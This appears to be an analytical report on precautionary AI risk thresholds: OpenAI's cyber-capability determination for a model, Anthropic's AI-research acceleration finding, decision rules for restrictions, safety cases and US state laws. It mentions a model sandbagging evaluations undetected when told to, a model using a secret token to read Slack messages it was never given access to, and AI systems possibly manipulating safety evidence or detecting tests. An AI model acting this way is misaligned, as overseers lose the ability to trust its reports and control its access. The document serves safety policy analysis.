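Two weeks after clearing Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the whole policy, including the AI R&D-4 threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Mowshowitz expects developers to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless, and to act as if a threshold had been crossed when a model is plainly risky but technically below it. Opus 4.6 fits the second prediction better than the first, because Anthropic wrote the risk report even though it could technically have skipped it. The first fits less well because Anthropic had not found the threshold crossed, and its reasons for rewriting the policy went far beyond this one rule.

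### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

OpenAI made its decision about Astra in two stages in less than a month. A model counts as Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention or, given only a general goal, devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra met this threshold. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. The company had rated no earlier model, including GPT-5.6 Sol, above High. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stressed that the assessment of Astra was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical.

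OpenAI nevertheless immediately monitored Astra more widely, paused some internal work, and began isolating test environments, restricting the model's access to networks and tools, and encrypting its weights more strongly. It also planned to have government agencies and safety organisations test the model. If OpenAI had waited for proof before taking these steps, it would have spent the next few weeks running a possibly Critical model under controls designed for a weaker one.

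Evidence from benchmarks and experts changed the assessment. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. The score was not conclusive because Astra might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. On this version, Astra managed to run code of its own choosing far more often than Sol, while writing much less text. During the test, it also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI began reporting to the software's maintainers.

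The experts then tried Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system. In the browser, it linked several new flaws into an attack that began when someone opened a web file, then escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer itself. In the operating system, it combined flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

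This is strong evidence of dangerous ability, but it does not quite match the definition. OpenAI's description of Astra corresponds to the first condition, which requires "many" critical systems and no human intervention. Its published examples involve one browser engine, one browser and one operating system, and experts led part of the work. OpenAI also said Astra needed no person to guide "each step", which is a weaker claim than needing no human help. OpenAI may have had unpublished evidence. Even without it, OpenAI was right to treat Astra as Critical, because a model that can do this to one leading browser can probably do it to others.

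OpenAI ran at least the V8 comparison with the wider access it gives security professionals, rather than the restricted access ordinary customers get. A capability assessment should work this way because it has to estimate what someone who stole or jailbroke the model could do with it.

In OpenAI's own pre-release tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Astra still answered about one in 12, so OpenAI also relied on the misalignment monitor, classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, and a stricter refusal policy for accounts it considers risky. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after the determination and 27 days after the first warning.

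In the safety overview that accompanied the release, OpenAI reported that Astra, when told to, could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected. Researchers call this sandbagging. It cannot explain Astra's own rating, because holding back can only lower a model's score. But the finding weakens any later claim that a model is safely below a threshold because it failed the tests. OpenAI saw sandbagging only when testers asked for it, so the finding does not show that models hide their abilities unprompted.

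### Anthropic's AI research threshold, November 2026

Anthropic's announcement about AI research appeared in an unusual place, its S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traced how the wording changed over three versions:

| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
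| 2 November | This had already happened in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress |

The determination rests on the part of the threshold about a doubling in the rate of AI progress, not the part about replacing Anthropic's researchers. In the Mythos 5.2 system card, dated 9 November, Anthropic had judged that the model itself did not meet the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because the earlier judgment was about a single model and the determination is about where the company's research is heading.

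There is a good argument for acting on expectations here. In the filing, Anthropic described much of its evidence as "derived from lagging indicators". A benchmark shows faster progress only after the faster research has produced a model, so a company that waits for the benchmark makes its safety decision after research has already sped up. However, outsiders cannot check Anthropic's expectations, because it did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

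### METR's assessment of the acceleration

METR had published the best outside evidence five days earlier. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal benchmark results, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

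The figure of two depends on how one measures it:

| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including recent internal ones | About 1.9 times |
| The same analysis under different treatments of the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's calculation from Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 times |

Mowshowitz (2026) gives the first of these figures in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and notes that the estimate was about 1.7 before METR added the internal models. People who can see only released models would therefore underestimate the acceleration.

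METR based its conclusion on these numbers and on evidence that readers cannot see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. It adds that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. METR's judgement deserves more weight than the public figures alone would support, because METR had the right to reveal whether its findings depended on redacted material and did so. However, readers cannot test that judgement without the redacted evidence.

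The last figure in the table shows how much wording can matter near a threshold. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic wrote there that the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

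METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so a rule that depends on whether the estimate is above or below 2 will give an almost arbitrary answer.

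In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) went further than her colleagues at METR, concluding on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She based this on the public report, having taken no part in the assessment and not having seen the redacted evidence. She also worked out how much AI must be helping each researcher if it has doubled the overall rate of progress.

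Cotra starts from the fact that models improve through more computing power and better methods. If each normally accounts for half of a year's improvement, and the contribution from computing power stays the same, methods must improve three times as fast to double the yearly improvement. If methods normally account for two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for some uncertainty, she uses a range of two to three.

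Better methods require researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of the work, so making methods improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much work. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra roughly estimates that it would take ten times as much work. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. The similarity between the two figures is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because METR had criticised Anthropic in May for relying on similar self-reports.

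In November Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and promised further reports. Version 2.2 of its policy would have required at least ASL-4 security, which is meant to stop thieves working for a state, if there were a "dramatic acceleration" in the rate of progress. The definitions in the two policies are not identical, but the February rewrite changed the consequences of such a finding because the current policy only recommends its strictest measures.

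### Was the early precaution in biology warranted?

The biology decisions of 2025 can now be compared with later evidence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent date from the same period, so the result suggests that neither would have turned many beginners into capable laboratory workers.

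The trial cannot exclude a modest benefit. Suppose it split the novices evenly, and half of those without AI could complete some task. The success rate with AI would then have to be about 72% for the trial to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. An increase from 50% to 60% would probably not have been statistically significant. If a project needs five such tasks in a row, that increase would raise the chance of finishing it from about 3% to 8%. Laboratory skill is also only part of the danger that Anthropic's threshold describes, which includes obtaining and using a weapon.

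In September 2026, 16 months after the release of Opus 4, Anthropic reported in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card that it was treating the model as having reached the lower of its two current weapons thresholds. That threshold concerns known chemical and biological weapons rather than new ones. The decision means that Anthropic's concern grew as its models improved, and that the company by then had more than a year of practice with the safeguards. It does not prove that the model posed the danger, because a developer can treat a model as over a threshold as a precaution.

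The early precaution looks justified, even though it may have prevented little or no harm in 2025. Anthropic described the extra computing its classifiers required as moderate and admitted that they would sometimes block legitimate questions. Both drawbacks are small compared with a biological attack, and a company that builds its defences only after a model has proved dangerous will spend the first months without them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company started work on ASL-3 before any of its models needed it because it expected the risk to rise with each release.

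This reasoning supports Opus 4's safeguards only because they blocked so little. If they had stopped hospitals and universities from using the models for ordinary biology, the trial's result would be a good reason to loosen them.

### Four kinds of trigger

Developers have used or proposed four kinds of trigger, which differ in what someone must establish before the safeguards apply. The email assistant examples are invented.

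| Trigger | Developer's use of it | Email assistant | What would show it was mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | Astra on 1 September 2026 | In a test, the assistant obeys a planted instruction | Other testers cannot reproduce the result |
| Not ruled out | Opus 4, ChatGPT agent, and Astra on 7 August 2026 | The company has run too few tests to exclude a serious leak rate | Better tests show that the ability or fault is absent |
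| Expected | Anthropic's declaration of November 2026 | Next month's model will probably be able to get around the approval step | The predicted change fails to arrive on time |
| Based on access | Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | An administrator connects the assistant to the client files | The assistant turns out to be unable to open them |

The table leaves out Opus 4.6 because Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, though with so little confidence that it published a risk report anyway. Astra appears twice because the trigger changed as evidence came in. Most of the restrictions on OpenAI's internal work began with the weaker trigger.

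Of these, an expectation is the hardest to hold a company to. If Anthropic had given a date and a size for the acceleration it expects, outsiders could later check the forecast and judge how much to trust the next one. The email company could likewise record which new ability it fears and when it will reassess, so that a temporary restriction does not become permanent because nobody remembers the reason for it.

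None of the five decisions was based on access, although Anthropic has had an access threshold since before Astra's release. Access is the easiest trigger for a company to check because an administrator can see in the settings which folders an assistant can open. By contrast, OpenAI needed weeks of expert work to decide what Astra could do. Reliance is harder to see because it grows without anyone changing a setting. Anthropic warned investors that, as it uses Claude to speed up its own research, it "may lose visibility across certain processes". A developer in that position would meet the reliance and access conditions before it could say with confidence what its agents were doing.

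## How much evidence should count as crossing a precautionary threshold

A precautionary threshold applies before anyone has established that a danger is real, so a company needs a rule for doubtful cases. Under a rule-out standard, it assumes that an agent has crossed the threshold unless the evidence shows otherwise. A company that waits for proof restricts the agent only after someone has demonstrated the danger.

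A company can rule out a danger without being certain. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* describes a procedure, adopted in October 2024, in which two executives judged whether the company had "sufficiently established" that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold. "Unlikely" might mean one chance in five or one in a thousand, and a company would need far more testing to support the lower figure.

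### The case for each standard

Waiting for proof protects people from restrictions they did not need. An employee whose email assistant cannot send messages loses time every day, while the harm the restriction guards against may never happen. Outsiders can also check a demonstration, whereas a company could use a suspicion that nobody else can check as an excuse to keep a profitable model for favoured customers.

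False alarms also reduce trust. Holden Karnofsky, who led the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, describes a "grey zone" in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), where a company can no longer argue convincingly that a risk is low but cannot show that it is high. He wrote that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence of high risk more than nine months after it applied its stronger biology safeguards. He thinks that if one company stopped work because of such inconclusive evidence, most people would see it as crying wolf.

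The main argument for requiring developers to rule out a danger, rather than waiting for proof of it, is that proof can come too late. An email assistant may leak a client's files before anyone has shown that it can. Careful studies are also slow. Anthropic found that more powerful models were already available by the time laboratory studies of biological risk finished. Tests also tend to understate what a model can do. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, points out that no group of testers can get a model to do everything that internet users will get it to do after release, so thresholds have to allow for abilities nobody has yet seen.

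If restrictions apply only after a company finds proof that its agent is dangerous, the company can avoid them by testing less. Under a rule-out standard, it has to test more to get fewer restrictions. This is a strong reason to prefer a rule-out standard when the developer controls both the agent and the tests. The standard still has to specify how much doubt is acceptable, because someone can always imagine another way for an agent to fail.

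### Sunstein's objection to precaution

The rule-out standard is a form of the precautionary principle, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein summarises in *Precautions & nature* (2008) as "Until safety is established, be cautious". Sunstein is also one of the principle's best-known critics. He criticises the strong version, in which whoever creates a potential risk carries the burden of proof and regulators must act even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. His criticism does not extend to the mild version in the Rio Declaration, which only rejects uncertainty as a reason for delay.

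*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) rejects the strong version of the principle because "it leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so a rule that forbids any option not shown to be safe forbids them all. Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to let an agent repair security flaws in its computer systems. The agent might damage patient records, but without it attackers would have longer to exploit the flaws. The hospital cannot show that either choice is safe.

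Sunstein, in *The Paralyzing Principle*, grants that precaution might work as a kind of insurance and make people attend to neglected problems, but he thinks this defence also fails because there are risks on all sides. The insurance comparison holds up better than he allows. Homeowners decide which risks to insure against by comparing the premium with the possible loss. A company can similarly compare the harm a restriction might prevent with the restriction's drawbacks, including the dangers it creates.

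Sunstein's objection therefore defeats a rule that considers the risks of acting but ignores the risks of holding back. It applies less to a capability threshold, which covers one danger and requires particular safeguards, usually without forbidding the model. But a company still has to compare both sets of risks, and it has not done so if it writes "cannot rule out" into its policy without estimating the downsides of its response.

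### A decision rule

The comparison needs four quantities:

- p, the chance that the agent has crossed the threshold;
- L, the loss if it has and the company does nothing;
- r, the share of that loss that the restriction would prevent;
- c, the cost of the restriction.

Without the restriction, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the expected loss is p × L × (1 − r), and the company also pays c. The restriction is worthwhile when it lowers the total, which happens when

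p × L × r > c

The cut-off for p is therefore c/(L × r). The figures that follow are illustrations, not estimates for any real agent. Let c be 1, which might stand for the time staff spend approving messages. If L is 200 and r is 0.5, the cut-off is 1/(200 × 0.5), or 1%. The company should require approval even if there is a 98% chance the assistant is harmless, because the remaining 2% is above the cut-off.

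By the same formula, a company that waits until it is 95% sure of the danger before restricting an agent is treating the restriction as 95% as harmful as the loss it would prevent. That could be right if the restriction closed a hospital's emergency department, but it is very unlikely for a confirmation prompt.

To account for Sunstein's point, c has to include the harm that a restriction does. If the hospital's restriction on its repair agent leaves serious flaws unpatched, c might be 25 instead of 1, and the cut-off would rise to 25%. A restriction on a security model can also fail if attackers soon find a substitute, as Commey's model of withheld releases illustrates. That lowers r, which also raises the cut-off.

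### What a clean test changes

Suppose the company initially estimates a 10% chance that its assistant is dangerous, and has a test that catches 80% of dangerous assistants and clears 90% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such assistants, 100 would be dangerous and 900 safe. The test would clear 20 of the dangerous ones and 810 of the safe ones. An assistant that passes therefore has a 20/830, or about 2.4%, chance of being dangerous, which is about a quarter of the original estimate but still above the 1% cut-off.

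If the test catches only 40% of dangerous assistants, it clears 60 of them, and the chance that an assistant that passes is dangerous is 60/870, or about 6.9%. The company has learned very little, although its report will still contain the words "no failures found". A developer that publishes a clean result should therefore also publish how often the test catches agents known to be dangerous, which it can measure by building some on purpose.

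A single test would need to catch about 92% of dangerous assistants to bring the chance below 1%. Two independent tests that each catch 80% would bring it to about 0.5%. But tests often share a weakness, and an assistant that can detect when it is being tested might pass both for the same reason.

A failed test does not prove that an assistant is dangerous either. The better test would flag 80 dangerous assistants and 90 safe ones, so a flag raises the chance that an assistant is dangerous to about 47%. A company waiting for proof would carry on despite those nearly even odds.

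The result is very sensitive to L, as the table shows for a restriction with the same cost and effectiveness.

| Loss if dangerous (L) | Cut-off for p | No test yet (10%) | Clean result, better test (2.4%) | Clean result, weaker test (6.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | No restriction | No restriction | No restriction |
| 50 | 4% | Restrict | No restriction | Restrict |
| 200 | 1% | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict |
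| 2,000 | 0.1% | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict |

After a clean result, the restriction is worthwhile only if L is above about 83 for the better test, or about 29 for the weaker one. The starting estimate also matters. If it is 2% instead of 10%, a clean result from the better test lowers it to about 0.5%, and the company could do without the restriction at an L of 200.

With an L of a million, the cut-off falls to one in 500,000, and no practical test could clear any agent. People can therefore always justify a restriction by imagining a worse disaster, or argue for a launch by imagining a milder one. The company should write down a range for L before it sees the test results. If the decision changes within that range, the company should tell the people who approve the launch and ask them to decide which losses they are willing to risk.

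The rule can also help choose between restrictions, because weaker evidence can justify a less costly one. Suppose that switching the assistant off would prevent the entire loss but cost 40. At a 10% chance of danger, requiring approval has a net benefit of 9, while switching off has a net loss of 20. After a failed test raises the chance to 47%, requiring approval has a net benefit of 46 and switching off has a net benefit of 54, so switching off becomes the better choice.

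### Setting the response in advance

An if-then commitment sets the response to a finding before anyone knows whether the finding will be inconvenient. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, propose starting from a risk tolerance, meaning the probability of harm multiplied by its severity over a period of time. They cite the US aviation regulator, which limits catastrophic failures to less than one per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. They would like regulators to set such limits for AI through a democratic process, and developers to state their own until then.

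The company then turns its risk tolerance into pairs of measurements. A risk indicator measures how dangerous the agent is, and a control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. The tolerance and the measured risk together determine how strong the controls must be. If the company cannot make them that strong, Campos and colleagues want development to stop until it can.

Suppose the company will tolerate one leaked client file from the email assistant every ten years. The assistant writes 25,000 messages to outsiders a year, and without controls one in 1,000 would leak a file, or 25 a year. The controls must therefore stop all but one in 250 of those leaks. Users who catch 19 out of 20 would still let through more than one a year. The company must find a better control, let the assistant write far fewer messages, or acknowledge that it will tolerate more leaks than it first stated.

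Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then policies in 2023, now thinks binding commitments are harder to get right than he expected. He credits Anthropic's policy with making the company much better at resisting jailbreaks, because many departments had to cooperate to meet a stated goal. But he worries that the policy's emphasis on stopping the theft of model weights drew effort away from ordinary security work. He also thought Anthropic could not meet the requirements of its next safety level in time without something like a long pause, and he felt that risk assessment came under distorting pressure as the company prepared for that level.

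Loosening a commitment can also harm people who acted on it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Karnofsky replies that people should judge a change on its merits, but those who relied on the earlier version cannot remake those decisions.

A reasonable compromise is to bind the company to a result and leave the method open. For example, the company could commit to letting through no more than one bad message in 250. That commitment would remain sensible if somebody invented a better safeguard than human approval, unlike a commitment to a particular approval screen.

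### When no strong model can be ruled out

As models improve, developers may be unable to rule out that any of the strongest ones has crossed a threshold. A short Bloomberg item, Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that by December 2025 OpenAI was planning as though each new model could pose a High risk. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it said it could not rule out the need for stronger protection because the model performed clearly better than its predecessor on key tests. Developers hope for that kind of improvement in nearly every new model, so the same reason could apply to most releases.

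Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company cannot argue strongly that the risk of them helping someone make a biological weapon is low. But the results don't show that the risk is high either, because making a weapon takes more than knowing the answers. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". If every new model might have crossed a threshold, that threshold no longer helps the company distinguish between models.

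This is less of a problem for inexpensive safeguards. People still consider airliner certification worthwhile even though every new design goes through it. If classifiers that block help with weapons cost little and rarely interrupt legitimate work, developers can put them on every strong model instead of arguing about which ones need them.

The objection is much stronger against expensive measures such as a long pause. "Cannot rule out" is true at both 2.4% and 47%, which can call for different responses. Karnofsky concludes that it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line". A company could use two lines, applying inexpensive safeguards when it cannot rule out a danger and reserving a shutdown or pause for when the danger is fairly likely. It would then have to estimate p at least roughly, which it can avoid when it says only that it "cannot rule out" a danger.

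A safety buffer, which sets the alarm below the dangerous level, does not solve this problem. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 70, models gain 10 points between tests, and outsiders can usually get 5 points more out of a model than the developer's testers. The alarm must then be set at 55. This gives the developer useful time to prepare safeguards, but a bigger buffer also puts more models in the doubtful range between the alarm and the dangerous level. Once all new models score above 55, the alarm no longer helps tell them apart. Anthropic's simple check for automated research stopped being useful in the same way.

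### Safety cases

A safety case is a better option because it lets a developer justify deployment without showing that its model is weak. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) describes a safety case as a report that sets out, with evidence for each step, why a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. For example, the developer can show that a strong model will be safe with read-only access, a monitor and no route to the internet. The developer also carries the burden of proof, which is fair because it knows the system best and can change it.

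For the email assistant, the main claim might be that it will not send client files to strangers. Two supporting claims could be that it rarely tries to and that the mail server blocks the attempts it makes. Evidence for the first could come from 3,000 clean tests, and evidence for the second from attempts to get past the server. The case also needs an argument connecting the evidence to each claim, such as a reason to think the tests resemble the real inbox.

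Developers can easily leave out the argument that links evidence to a safety claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published example for using evidence alone to support the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". Its broader criticism is that most safety cases proposed for AI cover only the moment of release. Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, and engineers in such industries now begin a case at the start of development and maintain it until they retire the system. An aircraft is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. An email assistant connected to every mailbox from the first day, then tested just before launch, has a much weaker case than one designed without a delete function.

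Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that exists only to justify a decision already made. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has objected that safety cases make people reason worse, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. This answers the objection in principle. But someone whose job is to argue that a product is safe will find it hard to look for reasons it isn't, so someone else should have the job of attacking the argument.

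Safety cases are also harder to make for agents. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that engineers first define the system's boundary and operating conditions, and usually concentrate on intended use. An email assistant can receive any message from a stranger, so its safety case has to cover hostile use from the start. Its boundary also changes whenever someone connects a new tool, and the original argument may then no longer describe the system in use.

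OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as in aviation is difficult, because models behave in new ways at each new level of ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that the most demanding cases consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence, since those systems may soon do much of the research behind a risk assessment. An email company has a small version of this problem if it asks the assistant to summarise the assistant's own logs.

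### Outside reviewers and expiry dates

Outside reviewers can correct for a developer's interest in the answer. Anthropic thinks third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. For now, Anthropic chooses the reviewers of its own risk reports, though since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve the choice. Buhl and colleagues want governments to help establish more independent reviewers.

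Independent reviewers are most useful for finding a missing argument or an unjustified assumption about L. They cannot supply an answer when nobody has run the necessary test, and a second reading of the same evidence does not remove the doubt. METR and Anthropic looked at much the same evidence about the pace of research, and neither could say with confidence which side of the threshold it fell on.

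An expiry date keeps a temporary restriction from becoming permanent through neglect. It also makes sense when a restriction becomes less effective over time. In Commey's example, well-resourced attackers find substitutes for a withheld model at a rate of 0.95 a year, so 39% still have none after one year and 15% after two. If the share of harm prevented starts at 0.5 and falls in the same proportion, the cut-off for p, the probability that the model is dangerous, rises from 1% to about 2.6% after one year and 6.7% after two. A model with a 2.4% chance of being dangerous would therefore justify the restriction at first but not after a year.

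This reasoning applies only to restrictions aimed at people who can go elsewhere. A rule that stops the email assistant from writing to strangers prevents just as many leaks in its second year as in its first. And if restrictions end automatically, a company can wait one out without learning anything about the danger. Each restriction should instead have a set date by which somebody must renew or lift it and give reasons. If nobody decides by then, a restriction against irreversible harm should stay in place and the question should go to someone more senior.

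Scheduled reviews alone are also too slow for agents, whose access can change in an afternoon. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed to considering at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating, and to revising them if new integrations increase the risk. For an agent, the commitment to revise after risky integrations will usually matter more than the six-month check.

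### Whether thresholds should count access

If a threshold is based only on capability, an assistant that drafts newsletters and one that can email every client file count as equally dangerous when they use the same model. In the illustration, L might be 10 for an assistant that only writes drafts, 50 for one that can write to colleagues, and 200 for one that can send client files to anyone. If the same clean test leaves a 2.4% chance of danger for each, the company could add no restrictions to the first two but should require approval for the third.

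Autonomy and reversibility also affect L. An assistant that works unattended for an hour can repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices. An email to a stranger is harder to undo than a calendar entry. Anthropic's usage threshold already combines reliance, access and autonomy, though it concerns global catastrophe.

There are good objections to adding these factors. A developer that wants to avoid a threshold could claim that its agent has little access, then let customers connect it to whatever they like. A capable agent may also obtain access that nobody gave it, as Astra did when it used a secret token to read Slack messages. And limits on access don't constrain someone who steals a model's weights and connects the model to their own tools.

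The last objection is decisive for weapons and cyberattacks by outsiders, where capability alone should trigger safeguards. For harm an agent does in its own job, the first two objections are reasons to measure access carefully. The company should count everything the agent could plausibly reach, including passwords in old emails, and reassess before each new connection. Leaving access out of the threshold would be worse, because an assistant's power to do harm can grow twentyfold while its capability score stays the same.

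### Three triggers for the email assistant

A new sending permission, a failed injection test and an unexplained action should each trigger a restriction on the email assistant, but for different reasons.

| Event | What it changes | Immediate response | What would clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone requests permission to send to outsiders | L rises, although the assistant is the same | The permission stays off | A safety case that covers outside mail |
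| The assistant obeys a planted instruction in a test | p rises sharply | Drafts only for everyone who uses that version | A fix that works on attacks nobody used to develop it |
| The assistant does something nobody can explain | p rises by an uncertain amount | It loses the permission involved, and investigators get a deadline | A cause that investigators can reproduce and correct |

Permission to send replies is the easiest trigger to enforce because an administrator has to change a setting to grant it. The trigger should apply before the change takes effect, however good the assistant's record is, because a year of accurate drafts is weak evidence of what the assistant will do when an attacker can receive its replies.

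If the assistant fails an injection test, the company should first check that the planted text caused the action. If it did, the test shows that the weakness exists, and the assistant should stay at draft level while the company finds out how often an attacker could exploit it.

An unexplained action is harder to judge because it may have caused no harm. Suppose the assistant searches the file store for the word "password", although nobody asked it to. If 30% of dangerous assistants and 2% of safe ones would do something like this in a given month, the event raises the chance that the assistant is dangerous from 2.4% to about 27%. These percentages are invented, but behaviour that is much more common in dangerous agents than in safe ones is strong evidence of danger even when it does no damage.

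OpenAI's 30-minute deadline for disproving its most serious monitoring alerts is already a rule-out standard. For slower investigations, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (2026) sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose unexpected or concerning behaviour. It was published with six reports from the previous six months. An email company needs much less, such as a one-page record of what the assistant did, who looked into it and what they found.

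An action is serious enough to trigger restrictions when the assistant accessed, changed or sent something outside its task and nobody can explain why. Ordinary faults, such as a rude draft or a missed deadline, should not count. The user can correct them, and staff would soon stop reporting them if they led to the assistant losing its permissions.

### When to lift a restriction

A restriction should end when p × L × r no longer exceeds c. Better tests may have lowered p, and the company may have reduced L by disconnecting the client files or delaying outgoing mail. A restriction on a model may have lost its effect, lowering r, because equally capable models are freely available, and c may have grown as more people came to need what the restriction blocks. If the company finds a safeguard that prevents as much harm with a lower c, it should switch to that.

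The absence of incidents during a restriction is weak evidence for lifting it. An assistant that cannot send email will cause no harm by email, however dangerous it would be without the restriction. To learn what would have happened without the restriction, the company should record each message the assistant tried to send and have reviewers judge whether it would have done harm. These records leave out attackers who have not targeted the assistant because it cannot reply, and only adversarial tests can show how it would respond to them.

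If an incident led to the restriction, investigators should first find the cause and show that the fix works on new cases. If they cannot find the cause, the company can still restore permissions unrelated to the incident. OpenAI did something similar after the Hugging Face break-in. It fairly quickly restored a limited and more secure way for models to run code, then reviewed each type of work separately before letting it resume, giving priority to safety research. It also trained and tested models on a smaller scale while its largest planned run stayed on hold. Some work was still on hold a month after the incident, and OpenAI said the cost and delay to its research were great.

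A company whose estimates are rough should also leave a gap between the cut-off for restricting the assistant and the cut-off for lifting the restriction. If it restricts the assistant when p rises above 1% and lifts the restriction when p falls to 0.9%, ordinary variation in test results could switch the sending permission on and off every month. Waiting until p is below 0.5% avoids this, though the restriction lasts somewhat longer. The person who decides should have no stake in the launch date and should record which of the four quantities changed, so that the next person can tell whether the reason for the decision still holds.

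## What laws and official guidance require

A company that limits its email assistant, tests it and widens its access in steps does most of this by choice. American state laws mainly require developers of the most powerful models to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act does this too and adds stricter duties for certain uses, such as hiring. Official guidance written for agents comes closer to setting rules for when to release them, but companies don't have to follow it.

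### Three state laws on frontier models

California's act covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same definitions, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Illinois's law closely follows both, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. A company that only connects another developer's model to its email inbox has no duties under these laws.

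| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Large developers must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new or substantially modified model | The same | A safety framework |
| Internal use | Summaries of risk assessments to the state, normally every three months | The same | Regular summaries to the state |
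| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year, from 2028 |
| Staged release | Not required | Not required | Apparently not required |

Neither California nor New York requires staged release. Illinois does not seem to require it either, since the main additions Davis Wright Tremaine lists are audits, stronger internal whistleblower channels and a ban on local AI rules.

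California's reporting deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. New York's runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Without the second condition, a developer could delay the deadline by putting off its determination. Both states require a warning to a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois developers must report to the state's emergency agency and its attorney general, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

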